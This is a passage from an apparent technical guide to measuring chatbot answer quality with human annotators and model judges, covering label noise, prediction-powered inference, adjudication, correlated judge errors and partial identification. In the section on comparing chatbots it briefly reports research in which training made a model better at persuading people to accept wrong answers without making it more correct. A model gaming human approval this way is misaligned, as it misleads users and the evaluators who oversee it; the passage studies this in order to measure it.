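Random noise is less harmful, but its effect depends on the type of label. Suppose people score answers on a numerical scale, and their errors average zero at every level of quality. Then b is zero and the noise only widens the interval. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the scores people give have a standard deviation of 2.5. Using human labels alone, the team then needs about 56% more of them to reach the same precision as it would with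 noise-free labels.

Errors can't average to zero in this way when the label is a category, because people can only mislabel a good answer as bad and a bad one as good. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* makes this point about misclassification in general. The point also applies to the ends of a rating scale, where errors can only lower the score of an answer that deserves 10 out of 10.

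With random flips, the bias b equals the flip rate times (1 − 2θ*), where θ* is the true share of acceptable answers, so b is zero only when half the answers are acceptable. Flipping 10% of labels lowers the chatbot team's rate only from 0.60 to 0.58, but it would lower a rate of 0.95 to 0.86. With the majority label of five independent annotators, each with a 10% flip rate, the rate of 0.95 would fall only to 0.94.

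In a regression, it also matters whether the noisy label is the outcome or a predictor. The table covers a linear regression with one predictor and noise unrelated to anything else in the regression.

| Kind of noise | Label is the outcome | Label is the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-zero errors in a score | Coefficient unbiased but less precise | Coefficient shrinks toward zero |
| Random flips of a yes-or-no label | Coefficient shrinks toward zero | Coefficient shrinks toward zero |

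If 10% of the human labels are flipped at random, a new feature that raises the acceptance rate by 10 points appears to raise it by 8. The same flips also shrink the estimate when the team uses acceptability to predict whether users come back. If 60% of answers are good and a good answer makes a return 10 points more likely, the estimate is 7.9 points. For a numerical predictor, the noisy scores above would shrink the coefficient to 64% of its true size. When a regression has several predictors, noise in one of them can bias the coefficients of the others in either direction.

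Systematic errors in human labels can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are long, 60% of long answers and 60% of short ones deserve acceptance, and the bad answers that fool people are all long. People then accept 80% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones. A regression on human labels gives a coefficient of 20 points for length, and PPI converges to the same coefficient.

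The annotators in this example label 90% of answers correctly, but that does not prevent bias when their mistakes are related to length. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* derives this kind of bias for imperfect labels from any source, including people, and warns against treating majority-vote labels as error-free.

### Correcting a judge that was right

Suppose the team replaces its judge with one that is never wrong, so that F equals Y* on every answer. This judge accepts 60% of the answers, and its uncorrected interval is 0.60 ± 0.010. The team then checks it against the annotators, who accept 70%. The judge accepts 0.60/0.70 of the answers that the annotators accept, so its measured sensitivity is 0.86. Its measured specificity is 1 because it rejects every answer that they reject.

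Both corrections now make the estimate worse:

- Plain PPI: the average of F − Y is −0.10, and 0.60 − (−0.10) = 0.70.
- Rogan-Gladen: (0.60 + 1 − 1) / (1 + 0.857 − 1) = 0.70.

The PPI interval is 0.70 ± 0.043, so using the 200 human labels has replaced a correct and precise answer with a wrong one.

The team couldn't detect the problem from the measured scores. The flawless judge agrees with the annotators on 90% of answers, while the team's current judge agrees with them on 90.5% but is right about only 81.5%. If the team chose by accuracy against the human labels, it would keep the current judge. Kappa is higher for the flawless judge, but only by 0.78 to 0.77. As Choi and colleagues point out, error rates measured this way describe agreement with the annotators, not correctness. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) compares this to the problem in medicine of evaluating new diagnostic tests against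 imperfect reference standards.

A judge that looks like this one exists. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%. Measured against the humans, the judge's sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.97, close to the figures for the flawless judge. PPI would raise the judge's acceptance rate by 9.9 points.

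Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether the raters or the judge was right. One reason to trust the two raters is that they had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and agreed closely with each other. The paper's explanation is that the judge was stricter and, for example, rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A lawyer might well want to reject those too. The four percentages are consistent with either possibility.

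### When the bias cancels in a comparison

A team that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better may hope that the bias cancels. For chatbots A and B, the difference in human acceptance rates is

(true rate of A − true rate of B) + (b for A − b for B)

so the bias cancels exactly if b is the same for both. If people instead make mistakes at the same *rates* on both chatbots, b usually differs a little, because one chatbot has more bad answers to accept. Say A has a true rate of 0.60 and B one of 0.65, and people accept a quarter of the bad answers from each. The human rates are 0.70 and 0.7375. B's lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.75, but the order is right. The order survives whenever the error rates are equal and people accept good answers more often than bad ones.

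Unequal error rates can reverse it. Suppose A's bad answers are more persuasive:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bad answers that people accept | 25% | 10% |
| Human acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.685 |

A now appears to lead by 1.5 points, although it actually trails by 5. The apparent order reverses when people accept fewer than about 14% of B's bad answers. With 200 human labels per chatbot, a 1.5-point gap would be smaller than the sampling error, but more labels would shrink that error and make the team more confident in the wrong winner.

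This is a realistic worry when one system has learned to win approval. The training that Wen and colleagues studied made people accept many more wrong answers but barely changed how often the model was right. Comparing the model before and after that training would show an improvement that is mostly better persuasion. Comparisons are safer when the systems have a similar style and training, such as two versions of a chatbot that differ only in the documents they search. Even then, the team is assuming equal error rates.

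### Why the labels cannot reveal the bias

A team can't find b by analyzing its labels more cleverly, and two imaginary worlds show why. World 1 is the running example, in which the annotators accept a quarter of the bad answers. In world 2, the annotators are always right and the chatbot is better than in world 1.

| Human | Judge | Share of answers, both worlds | Truly acceptable, world 1 | Truly acceptable, world 2 |
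|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 0.665 | 0.570 | 0.665 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The team sees only the first three columns, which are identical in both worlds, so any number it calculates from Y and F, such as an agreement score, a p-value or a corrected estimate, has the same distribution in both. No test on these labels can distinguish b = 0.10 from b = 0.

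The argument also limits how narrow a valid interval can be. An interval with 95% coverage of the true rate in both worlds must contain 0.60 and 0.70 each at least 95% of the time. It therefore contains both at least 90% of the time, so it is usually at least 10 points wide, even with a million labels.

Recording features of the answers, such as their length, doesn't by itself show whether the human labels are biased. If people accept long answers more often, it could be because long answers are better or because people are more easily fooled by them. Adding annotators doesn't help either, since they would agree with each other in both cases.

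Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a more general result in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Without further assumptions, if several language models label the same items and their errors may depend on each other in any way, the labels are compatible with every true rate from 0 to 1. The proof uses the case where good and bad items receive exactly the same mix of labels, so the labels carry no information about the truth. It requires only a finite number of possible label patterns, so the result also applies to one human label and one judge label, which have four patterns.

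They also prove that an interval procedure that guarantees 95% coverage of the true rate without further assumptions must therefore return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

Weak assumptions don't rule out labels that are unrelated to the truth, though few people would believe something so extreme of their annotators. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that it isn't enough to assume that good items are at least as likely as bad ones to receive positive labels, because this allows both to be equally likely. The two worlds in the table don't depend on this extreme case, since in both of them people accept every good answer and reject most or all of the bad ones. To tell such worlds apart, the team needs information from outside the labels, such as independently verified answers or credible limits on the annotators' error rates.

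### When human approval is the target

Many users of these methods would say they are interested in the human labels Y, not in Y*. For example, a company may want to know how many answers its customers would accept, and a Chatbot Arena win rate is by definition a rate of human preference. If the estimand is E[Y], b is zero by definition and the guarantees hold as stated.

The reply works for matters of taste but not for matters of fact. Teams can also confuse the two targets by estimating how many answers people accept and reporting the result as accuracy.

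Some items fall between these cases because they have more than one defensible label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) allows the true label of an ambiguous text to be undefined, and reports the range of results that the defensible labels would produce. If 56% of a chatbot's answers were clearly acceptable and another 8% could go either way, the acceptance rate could be anywhere from 56% to 64%. More labeling would not narrow that range, because it comes from an unsettled definition of "acceptable". *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that prediction-powered methods tend to address errors in labels, not the choice of definition.

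Even when approval is the target, the team has to decide whose approval counts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three raters assessed whether medical AI systems responded appropriately when information was missing. On the same 50 items, their approval rates were 0.52, 0.54 and 0.70. Grok, one of four model judges that rated the same responses, was 14 points more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians and 4 points stricter than the more lenient one, though the 4-point difference could be chance. PPI would therefore lower the approval rate from Grok's ratings or raise it slightly, depending on which clinician supplied the labels.

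Like the alt-test, the usual interval doesn't account for random variation in which annotators are chosen. Suppose acceptance rates in the chatbot team's pool of annotators had a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly the spread among these three raters. With three randomly chosen annotators who each label all 200 answers, the choice of annotators would contribute a standard error of 5.8 points, alongside the 2.2 points from plain PPI. Combined, these would make the interval for the whole pool about ±0.12 instead of ±0.043.

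More annotators help with this problem if they come from the right population. Thirty would bring the added standard error down to 1.8 points. But if the company wants to know what its customers think and recruits crowd workers who accept more than the customers do, hiring more crowd workers won't reduce the difference. This difference is a new b, with the customers' labels in place of Y*.

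## Reaching the truth when the human labels cannot be trusted

A team that suspects that its annotators share a mistake can pay for a few better labels, make assumptions about how raters err, or measure the errors on answers whose true label it already knows.

### Adjudicating a small sample

An adjudicator is someone who takes more care than the annotators could, such as an expert who opens every reference that an answer cites. Suppose an adjudicator determines the true label, Y*, for 50 answers that the team draws at random from the same source, separately from its other samples. The annotators and the judge label these 50 as well. The team can then chain two rectifiers, one from judge to human and one from human to truth:

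estimate = (average of F over 10,000) − (average of F − Y over 200) − (average of Y − Y* over 50)

In a typical sample, the annotators wrongly accept five of the 50 answers, so the estimate is 0.725 − 0.025 − 0.10 = 0.60. If the adjudicator is right, the estimate is unbiased for the true acceptance rate for the same reason that plain PPI is unbiased for the human acceptance rate.

As in plain PPI, the variances of the separate averages add up:

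0.199/10,000 + 0.094/200 + 0.09/50 = 0.0023

This gives an interval of 0.60 ± 0.094. The team could also skip the annotators and correct the judge directly against the adjudicated labels, or skip the judge.

| Labels used with the 50 adjudicated ones | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.136 |
| Judge only (one rectifier, F − Y*) | 0.114 |
| Human only (one rectifier, Y − Y*) | 0.105 |
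| Judge and human, chained | 0.094 |

The chain gives a narrower interval than direct correction here because the annotators mislabel fewer answers than the judge does (10% against 18.5%). If the judge made no mistakes, direct correction would give the narrower interval, about ±0.010 before allowing for errors too rare to appear in the 50 answers. The chain would give ±0.093 because it relies on the annotators' labels, which contain mistakes. The team can estimate both widths from the 50 answers because those answers have all three labels.

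Nearly 80% of the chain's variance comes from the adjudicated sample. More human or judge labels would therefore help little, and the team would need at least 385 adjudicated answers to reach ±0.03 this way. A small sample can also miss a small bias. If the annotators wrongly accepted 3% of all answers, a sample of 50 would contain no such mistake about 22% of the time.

The team can avoid new labeling by having the adjudicator review 50 of the 200 answers that annotators have already labeled, which gives an interval of ±0.092. But the team must choose those 50 at random. Many projects instead send an expert only the items on which annotators disagree. The annotators in this example never disagree, so the expert would have nothing to review and the team would go on reporting 0.70.

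### Adjudication in larger studies

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend the chain to regressions. Their method builds on design-based supervised learning, but the corrected label for each item now has up to three parts:

- a prediction of the true label from the judge's score, for every item;
- an adjustment for what the annotators' labels add, for the items that people labeled;
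- an adjustment for what the adjudicated label adds, for the items that an expert also reviewed.

The analyst divides each adjustment by the probability that the item received that kind of label. If people label 10% of items and an expert reviews a quarter of those, adjustments based on human labels are multiplied by 10 and those based on expert labels by 40. Experts can review disagreements more often than agreements, as long as every item that people labeled has some chance of review and the team records the probabilities.

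In simulations with 50,000 items, Chew and Williams estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. Ordinary design-based supervised learning, which treated the majority label of two annotators as correct, gave 95% intervals that never contained the true slope. Intervals from the raw human labels never contained it either, and all of these slope estimates were too low by at least 0.41. The average of the raw human labels, however, was off by less than one percentage point, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled.

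The chained method had coverage of about 95%, but so did a simpler method that used the adjudicated labels and ignored the annotators' labels. The annotators' labels reduced the variance by 32% in the easiest scenario, by 17% in a more realistic one, and by only 2% when the annotators were poor and expert reviews were scarce. These labels help only to the extent that they predict the expert's verdict better than the judge's score does.

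One shortcut is to train a model to predict the expert's verdict and treat its predictions as adjudicated labels. Without the third adjustment, coverage fell to 65%, 26% and 7% in the three scenarios because the standard errors did not account for the uncertainty in the predictions.

Chew and Williams also tested the method on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for personal attacks. It again had close to 95% coverage, but the "truth" was a consensus of other crowd workers. When they changed the target from that consensus to the share of workers who saw an attack, the bias of the raw human labels almost disappeared. This suggests that the experiment tested whether the method can remove individual disagreement, not whether it can correct a mistake that the whole crowd makes.

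The adjudicator's errors also carry over into the estimate. In a simulation where the expert was wrong 5% of the time, and more often on items with a high value of the main predictor, coverage fell from 94% to 78%. If the chatbot team's adjudicator were fooled by a fifth of the answers that fool the annotators, the estimate would converge to 0.62.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Latent-class models avoid adjudication by treating the true label as an unknown and estimating each rater's error rates from how the raters agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates every rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

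With three raters who accept or reject answers, there are seven unknowns: the true acceptance rate θ*, three sensitivities and three specificities. The raters can produce eight patterns of labels. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so seven shares are free to vary, just enough to solve for the unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they label items from two populations with different true rates. This gives six unknowns and six free shares, but each rater's error rates must be the same in both populations.

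Both models need conditional independence. Among answers with the same true label, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give formulas that show what the assumption does. Let J be a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Then

covariance between raters 1 and 2 = θ*(1 − θ*) × J₁J₂

T = θ*(1 − θ*)(1 − 2θ*) × J₁J₂J₃

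where T is the average product of the three raters' deviations from their own acceptance rates. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances removes every J. Call the result R. Then

θ*(1 − θ*) = 1 / (4 + R)

and the sign of T shows whether θ* is above or below one half, if all three raters do better than chance.

This fails when raters share errors. For example, when the three raters are two of the chatbot team's annotators and its judge, the covariance between the annotators is 0.21, and each annotator's covariance with the judge is 0.158. T is −0.063, so R is 0.76, θ*(1 − θ*) is 0.21, and the model estimates a true rate of 0.70. Because the model treats the raters' common view as the truth, it also estimates that the annotators never make mistakes and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The model fits the data perfectly, so no test of fit would reveal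 the problem, and adding the third annotator changes nothing.

An analyst can allow for some dependence among the judges, but then gets a range instead of a single estimate. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the true rate was 0.525 and the three-judge formula gave 0.502. When they allowed for as much dependence as the simulation contained, the range was 0.413 to 0.597. When they allowed for half as much, it was 0.457 to 0.547. They stress that the size of the allowance has to come from human labels or other outside evidence, not from the same three judges' labels.

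### Judges that fail together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges from different companies make independent errors, using nine models from seven model families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

Kohli measured independence with

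effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges.

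The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from the simulation. The Dawid-Skene algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of it on any dataset, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels.

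In these figures, a judge counted as wrong when it correctly disagreed with a mistaken human majority, so some of the shared "errors" may be correct answers. A judge that made the same mistake as the majority counted as correct, so the figures leave out those errors.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task where experts decided whether a model's feedback on a student's program was valid. Of the invalid feedback, 26% was missed by all 14 judges. Some shared misses are expected, because most judges caught less than a quarter of the invalid items. But if each judge had independently caught 20%, only about 4% of the items would have been missed by all 14.

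Jain and colleagues rejected feedback whenever at least four judges objected. This "minority veto" caught 31% of invalid items, compared with 19% for a majority vote. But no voting rule can catch an invalid item that no judge objects to, and they needed expert labels to find that four was the best threshold.

They also tried to estimate the judges' error rates from acceptance rates alone. Fourteen judges each assessed the feedback from 14 models, which gives 196 acceptance rates for 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates. Without expert labels, the worst error was still 15.8 percentage points. With expert labels for the output of five models, it was 1.2 points for the remaining model.

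The judges' acceptance rates alone cannot determine the overall level of the models' true rates, even if there seem to be enough equations. Each judge's acceptance rate is a straight-line function of a model's true rate, so if every true rate were five points lower, slightly more lenient judges could produce exactly the same 196 numbers. Determining the level requires outside labels or limits on how lenient the judges can be.

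### Rankings without true labels

Acceptance rates alone can determine the order of the models, though not their level. *LLMs Judging LLMs* proves that the order is correct for yes-or-no scores if the judge has the same error rates for every model and accepts good answers more often than bad ones, even when the error rates are unknown. The same two conditions preserve the order when annotators are biased.

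With three or more grades, the order can depend on those error rates. Suppose a judge scores two chatbots from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average if the judge is right | Average if half of the true 3s got a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Chatbot B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.35 |

Chatbot A is better if the judge is always right, but B is better if the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3. The scores can't show which case is true. Averaging more judges doesn't resolve this in general, because the same doubt applies to each of them.

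Equal error rates are the condition most likely to fail in practice, for example because judges may favor their own answers. The paper therefore excludes each judge's scores for its own answers. The order of yes-or-no rates can still be recovered with at least two judges and four candidates, but only if each judge treats all the other candidates alike.

### How wrong would people have to be?

Without an adjudicator, the team can still work out how its conclusion depends on the annotators' error rate. Let e be the share of bad answers that people accept. If people never reject good answers, the human rate of 0.70 implies

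true rate = (0.70 − e) / (1 − e)

The table adds the sampling error from plain PPI, whose interval for the human rate is 0.70 ± 0.043.

| Bad answers that people accept (e) | True rate | 95% interval if e is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

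If the team believes that e is between 10% and 30%, it should report a true rate between 0.57 and 0.67, or between 0.51 and 0.71 after including sampling error. More labels would narrow the second range towards the first, but not beyond it.

The team can also calculate the value of e at which a conclusion fails. For the claim that the true rate is above c, this value is (0.70 − c) / (1 − c). The claim that most answers are acceptable fails when e reaches 40%, and the interval includes one half once e reaches about 31%. The claim that at least 65% are acceptable fails when e is only 14%. Readers can compare these values with measured error rates. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted between 30% and 70% of wrong outputs, so a threshold of 40% is not reassuring for a chatbot trained to win approval.

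People may also reject a share m of good answers, which lowers the human rate and changes the denominator to 1 − e − m. If e is between 10% and 30% and m is between 0% and 5%, the true rate is between 0.57 and 0.71, so it could be slightly higher than the human rate.

This kind of analysis is a simple case of partial identification, in which the researcher reports every value compatible with the data and stated assumptions. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer use limits on sensitivity and specificity from external validation in the same way. The limits must concern the right rater. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* sets limits for the judge, so they do not limit e.

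Small error rates matter most when the item of interest is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers posts that break a platform's rules. If 0.1% of posts break the rules, and a labeler finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless posts, the measured rate is 0.19% and about half of the flagged posts are harmless. The paper's labeler is a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

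Partial identification also shows how an imperfect reference can affect a judge's measured accuracy. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines a diagnostic model that finds 95% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 95% of healthy people. The disease affects 10% of patients, and the reference labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The model's measured sensitivity can then fall anywhere from 0.63 to 1.00. It is highest when the model and the reference share their mistakes, raising false alarms about the same healthy people. It is lowest when they never raise false alarms about the same people and the reference catches every case the model misses.

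*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* follows the same logic when it reports ranges for ambiguous texts. Drawing one annotator's label at random for each text and averaging the results would instead give the interpretations weights that nobody has justified.

Researchers can also run a sensitivity analysis on rankings. *LLMs Judging LLMs* describes a Bayesian version that lets judges treat different models differently and varies the size of that difference. On graduate-level science questions, rated summaries and chatbot conversations, the ranking hardly changed. It was less stable on the mathematics problems and the knowledge test MMLU Pro, where the correlations between the original ranking and the one that allowed the most variation were 0.86 and 0.77 respectively.

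The paper then compared the method's 95% Bayesian intervals for each model's rank with intervals from an ordinary bootstrap, which counts only sampling error. On the science questions, the bootstrap intervals contained the correct rank 56% of the time and the Bayesian intervals 89%. On MMLU Pro, the figures were 47% and 100%. On the mathematics problems, the Bayesian intervals contained the correct rank only 74% of the time, so even a deliberately cautious analysis can underestimate how much judges vary.

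### Changing the answer but not its content

A randomized experiment can measure some biases without any true labels. For example, a team can write a plain and an assertive version of each answer and show every annotator a random mix of the two. Both versions are equally correct, so any systematic difference in how often annotators accept them comes from the tone.

Suppose annotators accept 65% of 200 answers in the plain version and 75% of another 200 in the assertive version. The estimated effect of tone is 10 points, plus or minus about 9. The judge can label both versions of all 10,000 answers, which makes the effect of tone on its labels much easier to measure. If the judge and the annotators both favor the assertive version, they share that bias.

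However, the experiment measures only the difference in acceptance between the two tones, not the error in the labels. If 40% of the chatbot's answers are assertive, an effect of 10 points means the overall acceptance rate is 4 points higher than it would be if all answers were plain. Subtracting those 4 points brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the assertive tone makes people accept bad answers. The plain tone may instead make people reject good ones. Telling which explanation is right requires true labels for at least some answers.

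It also reveals only the biases that someone thought to test. In the running example, bad answers might fool people, whatever their tone, because nobody clicks on the references. The team could test this by removing the references from half of the answers, but that would also change the content and make good answers less valuable. Length raises the same problem, because few rewrites make an answer much longer without adding information. Even careful rewrites, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, can change more than one thing.

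Researchers also alter items to measure how stable a verdict is. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats items, judges and changes to the items as sources of variation, and uses them to estimate the reliability of a panel's verdict on a single item without needing its true label. Reliability here means stability, so a panel that accepts a false claim in every wording counts as highly reliable even though it is wrong.

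### Items with known answers

The team can measure e by mixing in answers whose true labels it knows, such as calculations, programs with thorough tests, or correct answers with a mistake inserted. If it adds 100 bad answers and the annotators accept 25, then e is 0.25 ± 0.085, and the formula from the sensitivity analysis gives a true rate of 0.60. Combining the uncertainty in e with that of plain PPI gives an interval of ±0.073. The team should also include good answers, to check that annotators rarely reject them.

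This interval is narrower than the ±0.094 from 50 adjudicated answers, and known answers are easy to reuse. But it is valid only if people miss the chatbot's own mistakes at the same rate as the inserted ones. If they accept only 10% of the inserted mistakes but 25% of the natural ones, the estimate is 0.67 instead of the correct 0.60, and adding more test items makes the team more confident in the wrong figure. Items are often checkable because their mistakes are clear-cut, which also makes those mistakes easier to notice, so an overestimate seems likely.

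Nobody appears to have measured how well annotators' error rates on checkable answers carry over to answers that can't be checked. For model judges, there is evidence that error rates vary a great deal with the item. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of judges that decide whether a software agent completed a task on the web. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18%, 36% and 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long records could come from harder tasks. But corrections based on other agents' error rates were reportedly off by as much as 19 points.

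Ameur and colleagues also simulated four agents whose records differed. Correcting each agent's results with average error rates, even exact ones, gave estimates that were off by up to 25 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. The natural way to fix this is to measure error rates separately by length, type of task and number of tool calls, but that created 48 groups. On average, only 21% of an agent's records fell into groups with enough labels of both classes when there were 600 expert labels, and still only 80% when there were 4,800.

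For groups without enough labels, the cautious option is to make no assumption about the rate. In one example, 20% of the records were of a kind the experts had never labeled. Assuming nothing about those records gave a range of 0.445 to 0.645 for the overall success rate, which contained the true value of 0.525. Applying the error rates from short records to the rest gave an estimate of 0.431, which is outside that range.

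A random audit avoids the problem because experts label a sample of the items under evaluation. In the four-agent simulation, an estimator based on such an audit had a bias below 0.3 points and coverage of about 94% to 95%. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend audits as the default and panels of judges as a sensitivity analysis. The chatbot team's audit has to use the adjudicator's labels, since labels from the team's usual annotators would produce 0.70 again.
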